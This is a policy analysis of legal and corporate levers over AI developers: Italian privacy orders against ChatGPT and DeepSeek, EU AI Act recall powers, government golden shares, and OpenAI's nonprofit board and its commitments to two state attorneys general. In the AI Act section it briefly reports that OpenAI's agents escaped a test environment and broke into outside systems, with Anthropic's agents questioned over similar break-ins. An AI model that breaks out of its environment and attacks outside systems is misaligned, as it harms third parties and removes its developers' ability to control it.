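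The judgment annulled the fine and the campaign but did not concern the 2023 block. Article 66 of the GDPR still allows any national authority to take urgent provisional measures for up to three months, even against a company with its European base elsewhere. The Garante could therefore probably block ChatGPT again briefly, but a lasting decision would be up to Ireland.

Within a month, the block led OpenAI to change how it treated Italian users. The fine took far longer to impose, and after almost three years of proceedings OpenAI had paid none of it. OpenAI could keep operating while it contested a fine, but it lost users every day the block lasted.

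### The order DeepSeek refused

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on January 15, 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On January 28, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and why. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

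The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) used the same article of the GDPR as the ChatGPT order. This time the full board decided, and it called the limit "definitive" although the investigation was still open. The board found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. It also found that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It rejected the claim that DeepSeek was not in the Italian market, because people in Italy were using the service.

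When the Garante issued the order, it knew that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. The order took effect on receipt, and in it the Garante warned of criminal penalties and fines. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But DeepSeek had no office in Europe, so the Garante had little it could seize.

The Italian journalist Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that after the app was removed from the stores, it still worked for anyone who had already downloaded it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation. It could not order the providers to block the site, because Italian law allows such orders for pirated football and illegal betting but not for breaches of privacy. The association, which did not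 include the largest providers, said it was open to discussion but did not block the site.

The best evidence that the block failed comes from Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), which was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up. Its decision of December 16, 2025 describes the web version as accessible from Italy, and officials had recorded a conversation with the chatbot six days earlier. AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek promised to add warnings in Italian and to show Italian terms of service to anyone with an Italian internet address. It thus accepted improvements to a service that another Italian regulator had ordered DeepSeek to stop providing to Italians.

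DeepSeek cooperated with Italian regulators when a request was easy to meet and let it keep its Italian users. It had attended a hearing with AGCM and revised its promises twice. OpenAI had stronger reasons to obey the Garante because it was selling subscriptions and had just set up an Irish subsidiary.

The order still seems to be in force. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), its annual press summary, lists the order among the regulator's most important actions and doesn't mention a later fine or a decision to lift the order. No court seems to have ruled on it.

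### Open weights after a ban

Even if the Garante had succeeded in closing the website, people in Italy could have kept using DeepSeek's models. datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that the model and its code were freely available to use and modify. The order covered only the "DeepSeek service", meaning the app, website and related software that the two companies ran themselves.

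A company in Milan could download the weights and run the model on its own servers without sending anything to DeepSeek. It could also rent access to a copy from another business. Microsoft, for instance, added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Azure cloud service on January 29, the day before the order. The order did not apply to Microsoft. The number of people in Italy who used such copies is unknown.

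This result was acceptable for the problem that worried the Garante. Its main complaints were about what DeepSeek did with users' data, and someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer gives DeepSeek no data. In its ChatGPT order, the Garante had also objected to the use of personal data in training. That objection would have applied to every copy of the weights, but the Garante did not raise it in the DeepSeek order.

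The same kind of order would work badly against a model whose capabilities were dangerous, such as one that gave novices usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Closing the developer's website would stop only casual users, whose requests the developer could at least monitor and refuse. A regulator could still pursue businesses that offered the model to others, but it would have to find them and act against them one at a time.

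### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

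These rules have applied to providers since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. As proposed, it left the powers below unchanged, and they took effect on their original date.

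| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than thirty providers |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | None |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None |

The Commission normally begins by questioning the provider. If the answers don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require the provider to give them access, including to source code. A panel of scientific advisers can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

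The Commission can then ask the provider to fix a breach or reduce a risk, though the AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments in these talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Garante negotiated a similar agreement with OpenAI in 2023, but ChatGPT was already offline in Italy at the time.

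Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the last resort. Under the Act's definitions, which were drafted for AI systems, a withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while a recall retrieves or disables what customers already have. The provider of a hosted model could do both by switching off access in the EU. The provider of an open model could withdraw it by deleting its download page, but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

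The Act sets few conditions for a recall. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, which, like any measure, need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model. A court would probably want a good reason for skipping the evaluation, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

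Under Article 93, the Commission also has to request a recall, which the provider then carries out itself. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a serious sum but perhaps less than it would lose by leaving the European market. The Act as adopted in 2024 has no daily penalty for model providers, unlike the FRONTIER Act in the US House.

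Collecting the fine could also be difficult. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, though some open models are exempt. DeepSeek ignored a similar requirement in the GDPR, and a fine under the AI Act would be no easier to collect from a company without European assets.

Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU product-safety law gives manufacturers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the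 fine.

### Only questions so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients and two lines of inquiry, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency.

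The Commission's language became sharper in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order". Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. No request for a recall followed the warning.

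In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Office did so because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

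One likely reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. If their model was not yet on sale in the EU, OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no authority over the test, even though the agents attacked a real company. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could recall a model from customers but would have little control over how its developer used it internally before release.

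The Act also does not require providers to wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But a company can launch without an evaluation, so the Commission would have to notice a dangerous model and act in time. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

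### Emergency orders and step-by-step enforcement

The Garante issued an order ten days after the ChatGPT bug, and one against DeepSeek two days after it first asked questions. By December 2, a hundred days after the AI Office sent its first questions, there was no public sign of an evaluation. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI Office's questions were routine and nobody had shown that a model on sale in Europe needed to come off the market immediately. But it shows how long the ordinary procedure could take if the Commission followed every step.

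The Garante moved quickly partly because it checked very little first. It blocked ChatGPT without first questioning OpenAI, relying on press reports and a quick look at the service. Its January 2025 order against DeepSeek cites a privacy policy updated in December 2025, presumably meaning 2024. That error was harmless, but a mistake about a model's abilities might not be. One reason the Garante gave for blocking ChatGPT was that the chatbot sometimes said false things about people, but that reason would have justified blocking every chatbot then available.

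OpenAI's main protection came after the order, when it met the Garante's board within six days and had a written list of requirements within two weeks. This was much better treatment than Anthropic got from the US Commerce Department in 2026, because OpenAI could read the conditions and the Garante published them. OpenAI could also have appealed to a court, but the fine shows how slow that might have been.

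Under the AI Act, a provider would normally get a hearing before losing access to the market, and the AI Office would have had a chance to test the model. These safeguards matter more for the Commission than for the Garante, because a mistaken recall would affect 27 countries instead of one. But a dangerous model could stay available during the questions, the evaluation and the hearing.

Under the exception for urgent cases, the Commission could in theory act almost as fast as the Garante. But its small staff would have to quickly assemble evidence strong enough to defend the decision later. If a provider then refused to recall its model, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings and hold another hearing before imposing a fine, and the model could remain online in the meantime.

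## Golden shares: US Steel and the proposals for AI companies

Italy's regulator and the European Commission act on AI companies from outside, but a government can also hold a veto inside a company through a golden share. Governments have usually created golden shares when privatising companies they considered strategic. Mondaq's *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* gives Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both arms makers, as examples. No American AI developer is known to have issued a golden share to a government, but the US government has had one in US Steel since June 2025.

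### How Washington got a veto over US Steel

In December 2023, Nippon Steel of Japan offered to buy US Steel. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers and can impose conditions to protect national security. CFIUS found that the deal threatened national security but could not agree on conditions, so the decision went to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. His order expressly left later presidents free to reconsider. President Trump ordered a new CFIUS review in April and approved the takeover in June, after the companies signed a national security agreement that included the golden share. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, calls it the US government's first golden share.

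The agreement itself is secret, but US Steel had to file its new charter publicly. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause, under which the company needs written consent to:

- change its charter
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- reduce or delay the investment promised in the deal
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035
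- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases
- make a large acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers
- sell steel for six months at an average of less than 85 percent of a published index
- take direct financial aid from the Japanese government
- cut employees' base pay before June 18, 2030
- make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States

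Some of these vetoes have exceptions, such as for temporary idling. The companies also announced a veto over moving jobs abroad, but the clause does not include it, and it may exist only in the secret agreement.

The clause names Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. At any other time, consent must come from the agencies that monitor the deal, which Techdirt identifies as the Treasury and Commerce departments. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's seat on the board. The companies had described that seat as being for an independent director.

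Under the clause, any listed action the company takes without consent is "null and void". A court can treat a sale or a change of name as though it had never happened, but voiding a plant closure is less effective because someone still has to restart the plant. The Harvard comment describes the government's rights as enforceable, but it also cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who argued in a piece for the Atlantic Council that the enforcement options were relatively weak.

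US Steel would find it hard to escape the veto. It cannot amend the charter without the government's consent, and no court can review the president's finding that the takeover threatened national security. A court could review the agreement's terms, but those terms only have to resolve a threat that the executive branch defined. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the only binding decision on the limits of this law, an appeals court required the government to provide little more than notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

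The government had this leverage over US Steel because the buyer was foreign. No foreign company is taking over OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both American. CFIUS can also review a smaller foreign investment in sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets, but it usually can't review a purely passive one. To get a golden share in most American AI developers, the government would need a new law or the company's agreement.

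### The threat over Granite City

In September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, US Steel announced it would close the Granite City plant, where 800 people worked. On September 20, Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Trump had used the golden share to stop the closure. According to a White House statement quoted by Bernard (2025), the administration had blocked it "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". US Steel kept the plant open and announced in December that it would restart a blast furnace there.

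When a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the following June whether the government had exercised the share, he answered, "A little bit." CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* adds that he indicated the government had not had to use it because the two sides had mostly agreed. Most likely, nobody formally refused consent, and the company gave way to a warning.

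Lutnick also said that US Steel's chief executive could settle a question with a one-minute call to him or a thirty-second call to Trump. Such calls leave no written reasons for the decision, and outsiders cannot know which plans the company has dropped before announcing them.

The veto also covers only the decisions on its list. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law report, points out that US Steel can still move jobs to non-union plants, which was one of the steelworkers' main fears about the takeover. The Harvard comment describes the share as perpetual, but the protection for Granite City ends in June 2027, after which the company can close the plant without anyone's approval.

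### Owning shares without a veto

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already been awarded or promised. Intel called the stake passive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, which discourages that decision but does not forbid it. Unlike the government's golden share in US Steel, which carries a veto but no financial stake, its Intel shares give it no formal veto.

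An ordinary shareholding can still work as a veto if it is large enough. If a resolution needs a fraction $m$ of the votes, a shareholder with a fraction $s$ can block it alone when

$$s > 1-m.$$

Shareholders need more than a third of the votes to block a resolution that requires two thirds. A 5 percent shareholder can almost never block anything alone.

Chinese state bodies hold small stakes, often called special management shares, in technology companies. In April 2021, a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the maker of TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. According to Techdirt, TikTok says the arrangement concerns only the Chinese business.

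The other two directors can outvote the state's, so the state's influence probably depends more on whom its director represents than on the director's vote. One of the investors is a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also decides whether companies may release a chatbot to the public. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has so many ways to steer AI companies that it has little need to take them over. A government without those other powers would achieve much less by buying a 1 percent stake.

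### Sanders's tax and the White House talks

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax is 50 percent of a company's equity, due 90 days after the bill becomes law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which opposes the bill but describes its text in detail, explains that the government would receive newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to give the government half.

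A public fund would hold the stock and pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares and choose directors in proportion to the stake. They would have to vote for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that this would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

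It is less clear whether the government could block a model release. With exactly half the votes, it could defeat any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Managers usually decide when to release a model without a vote by shareholders or even the board, so a tie would leave them free to go ahead. To stop a launch, the government's directors would first need at least one other director's support to adopt a rule that launches require board approval. A tied board vote would then stop a launch.

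Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

The Trump administration has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Senior officials reportedly talked to AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, about companies giving the government shares whose returns might go to American households (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each contribute 5 percent (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). On August 28, the Congressional Research Service still described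 the White House plans as discussions. Congress would have to create a fund and choose an agency to hold the shares, according to *AI*, from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank.

| Arrangement | Government's share of profits | Government's control | Could it block a model release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over listed decisions; one director | Yes, if an AI company's list included releases |
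| Intel stake | About 10% | Votes with the board on most matters | No |
| State stake in ByteDance's subsidiary | 1% | One of three directors | Not by voting alone |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half the votes and half the board | Only if releases needed board approval |
| Altman's suggestion | 5% | None reported | No |

### What European courts require

European governments have used golden shares for decades, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck many of them down. The Court treats a golden share as a restriction on the free movement of capital, because investors are less willing to buy into a company if a government can overrule them. A government can justify the restriction on grounds such as energy security, but only if the restriction goes no further than that purpose requires.

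On June 4, 2002, the Court struck down France's golden share powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and upheld Belgium's over two gas companies. France could block large shareholdings in Elf-Aquitaine and sales of some of the company's key assets. The Court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in its oil supply, but ruled against it because no precise criteria limited when the government could refuse. Belgium could veto decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, but the companies did not need approval in advance. The minister had to object within a strict time limit, on energy policy grounds and with written reasons that a court could review.

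The US Steel clause looks more like France's power than Belgium's. It lists specific actions, but the company needs consent before taking them, and the clause neither sets a deadline for an answer nor limits the grounds on which the president can refuse. European law does not apply to the clause, though it would apply to a French golden share in Mistral, the AI developer based in Paris.

A golden share can be effective even if it is unlawful. On June 30, 2010, Portugal used one to stop Portugal Telecom from selling its stake in the Brazilian phone company Vivo to Telefónica of Spain, although about 74 percent of shareholder votes favoured the sale. Eight days later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Portugal's special rights broke EU law. Telefónica still had to negotiate, and it raised its offer from €7.15 billion to €7.5 billion before the sale went through on July 28. The ruling came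 unusually soon after the veto because the case had begun more than two years earlier. A company that had to sue after the veto would have waited far longer.

### A golden share over model release

A golden share designed for AI safety could copy Belgium's time limit and written reasons. Its terms might be:

1. The company must notify the holder before it opens a covered model to outsiders other than agreed testers, publishes its weights, lets it change code or train other models inside the company, or weakens a safeguard. It cannot amend these terms without the holder's consent.
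2. A model is covered if it scores above a set level on agreed tests of hacking, biological weapons knowledge or automated AI research. The holder may object only if an independent tester finds that the risk is too high even with the safeguards, by a standard written into the charter.
3. The holder has 21 days from receiving the test results to object in writing, and can extend this once by 14 days. If the holder does not answer, the company may offer hosted access but may not publish the weights.
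4. If the company ignores an objection or does not wait for an answer, its cloud provider, which has also signed the agreement, must cut the model off when the holder asks. The holder can also seek an injunction.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the first section, issues such a share to a safety agency. Larkfield sends the agency test results for a new model on March 1. The agency has until March 22 to object, or until April 5 if it extends the deadline. If the agency doesn't respond in time, Larkfield can put the model online, because the agency could still ask for a shutdown under other laws if something went wrong. A shutdown would come too late if Larkfield had published the model's weights, so the agency's silence counts as a refusal to let Larkfield publish them.

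The fourth term is the easiest to evade. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider that could cut it off, and a company that secretly uses a model internally will not send the notice that starts the time limit. To enforce the term, the holder of the golden share would also need inspectors.

Someone other than a government could also hold the golden share. Anthropic's Class T share, for instance, resembles a golden share held by a trust. The choice of holder matters a great deal because the main objections concern the holder's motives.

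### Objections to a government veto

A politician with a veto can demand something in return for not using it. Techdirt calls the US Steel arrangement the personal capture of a company by one politician. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside, thinks the share could help the steelworkers' union under a reliably pro-union president, but calls it "a wild card" otherwise. The Harvard comment replies that a golden share requires the company's consent and contains many terms that CFIUS has imposed before. The point about consent is weak, since Nippon could not complete its purchase without the government's approval. The comment argues more convincingly that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban, because its holder can listen to the company and allow a decision that a ban would block even after the ban had stopped making sense.

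Giving the holder of a golden share discretion helps only if somebody can check how the holder uses it. When the US government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the programme. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) finds no comparable oversight of the current holdings. Limiting the grounds for using a golden share, requiring written reasons and allowing court review would prevent some abuse, but an official could still pressure the company by threatening its government contracts.

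A government that owns part of a company also has a conflict of interest in regulating it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A 5 percent stake would be worth $150 billion, and an official who delayed a major model might reduce the value of a public fund. This is a good argument against giving a safety regulator a share of the profits, but it does not apply to a golden share without economic value. Sanders's commissioners would face more of this conflict, despite their duty to put public aims first, because the stock they voted would also fund payments to the public.

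The American Action Forum objects that government directors at every large AI company would have a reason to manage the whole industry instead of making each company compete. That would probably be bad for prices and products, but it could be useful for safety, because a company may be more willing to delay a dangerous model if the government can make its rivals wait too. A golden share limited to model releases would let the government delay releases across the industry without putting officials on competing boards.

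The R Street Institute uses historical examples to argue that government stakes lead to stagnation and cronyism. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's shares in Deutsche Telekom, and Airbus's troubles with the A380 airliner partly on a fight between France and Germany over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent, then helped defeat a resolution to keep one vote per share. The resolution needed two thirds of the votes cast, so France and other shareholders could block it with just over a third.

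The Renault case is good evidence that a government will use its shares to protect its own influence. The German case is much weaker. R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, but the Norwegian state owns most of Telenor and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so public ownership alone cannot explain the difference. R Street also concedes that Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing.

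R Street calls all of these "golden shares", but they were ordinary shareholdings whose owners could press for jobs, dividends and national prestige. A veto limited to dangerous releases would give a government fewer ways to interfere. But R Street asks whether a government with such a stake would start to influence what models tell people, and the US Steel case gives no evidence that it wouldn't. If the second term above let the holder object to "harmful content", an official could hold up a model for its political answers and call it a safety decision.

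## OpenAI: the nonprofit board and the state attorneys general

A nonprofit can hold much the same veto as a government with a golden share. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has special shares that let it appoint every director of the business, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made sure that the nonprofit kept control. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors had even broader powers and used them to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later.

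### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft and others could invest. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the whole organization and chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter explain that the directors seem to have had no duty except to the mission, which was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) for the benefit of all humanity. The subsidiary warned investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49 percent of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

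In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Only directors could elect or remove directors, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. At noon on Friday, November 17, he learned on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Worries about safety apparently played a part, and personal friction may have too. One complaint that emerged later was that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened.

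Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft had heard the news minutes before the public. It promised to work with the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

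On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. On Wednesday, November 22, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

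No court or regulator overturned the dismissal. The directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but most of its value depended on employees who were free to leave. If they had gone to Microsoft, they would have done much the same work under Altman, and the nonprofit would have had no say in it. The director who accepted the company's destruction may have been right about the law, but it would not have stopped the research. Employees also owned part of the business, so they stood to lose money if it collapsed, and the board's vague explanation gave them little reason to accept the loss.

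Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors endangered investors and also defeated their own purpose, because the people most concerned about safety ended up leaving. The danger to investors is hard to dispute. The claim about safety is less certain, since two of the people whose departures Fried and Reiter cite, Sutskever and Mira Murati, had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They may have left later for reasons that had little to do with the failed dismissal.

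### How the states kept the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control and become a large but ordinary shareholder. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. The plan would also remove the cap on investors' profits, a change SoftBank had made a condition of new funding.

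OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. His office investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

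That amounted to a veto, although neither state formally issued one. It came before the change took effect, when stopping it was still easy. The attorneys general kept pressing OpenAI on other subjects, and in September they wrote to the company about "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety for children, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported. They let the revised restructuring go ahead on October 28.

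The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft with 27 percent. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still control the board. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months if holders of two thirds of their votes agree. This power is weak because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choice.

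### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release. The committee dates from 2024. The Decoder reported that year that senior managers would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models and that it could delay a launch "along with the full board". Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

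The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta and OpenAI, sets out the committee's powers more fully. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

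On paper, the committee has more power over releases than the European Commission does, because it can act before launch and without evidence of a breach. But the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority are both secret. Outsiders therefore don't know what counts as a safety decision, or whether the committee can stop a training run or the internal use of a model. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract, but its board would have to make that decision, and nearly all the board's members help to run the company.

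### The commitments to Delaware and California

The two states obtained nearly identical terms, which the table lists in the order of the California agreement. The table's last column relies mainly on a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Foundation and company both stay in California (California only) | Both are still there |
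| Control | Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them | Unchanged |
| Mission | Company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter | Charter is still online |
| Directors' duties | Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public | No reported change |
| Foundation's consent | Company needs it to change its mission or governance rules, sell major assets, issue more Class N or other director-electing stock, or weaken Class N rights | No known breach |
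| Safety decisions | Company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider profits | Clause is in the company's charter; critics doubt that directors follow it |
| Safety committee | Belongs to the Foundation and can halt releases | Committee has asked for delays |
| Committee chair | Stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers | Kolter remains chair |
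| Young users | OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | New protections, which critics call inadequate |
| Resources | Company gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one more Foundation director besides the chair stays off the company's board | Done in September 2026 |
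| Independence | Most company directors are independent, as are all members of three key committees | Company has not said who sits on those committees |
| Public report | Company reports on its mission at least once a year | None by September 2026 |
| Meetings | State officials can meet Foundation directors twice a year and executives every quarter | Nothing public |
| Notice | Foundation gives 21 days' warning of certain changes | No known case |
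| Experts | Foundation pays for experts who help the state to review those changes | No known case |
| Training | Directors on both boards study their separate duties every year | Nothing public |

In its Charter (third row), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's recommitment to this promise, but noted that it would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

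### Notice, duration and breach

The 21-day rule applies before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes or materially weakens its Class N rights. In California it also applies to moving either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before it releases a model.

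Suppose the Foundation wants to approve a merger that would give someone else control of the company, and it emails notice to California's attorney general at 5:30 pm on Friday, March 5, 2027. Because the email arrives after office hours, the notice counts as filed on Monday, March 8, and the Foundation may consent 21 days later, from March 29. If the notice leaves out a material fact, the 21 days do not start. Meanwhile, the attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

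If the attorney general objects, the agreement does not require the Foundation to wait longer than three weeks. To stop the merger, California would have to go to court under its ordinary powers over charities, all of which it expressly reserved. Three weeks is a short time to study a deal of that size, but it is probably long enough to prepare a request for an injunction.

California promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given the state accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hid something important, California could still object. But undoing the restructuring would now be very difficult, because investors put another $122 billion into the company in March 2026.

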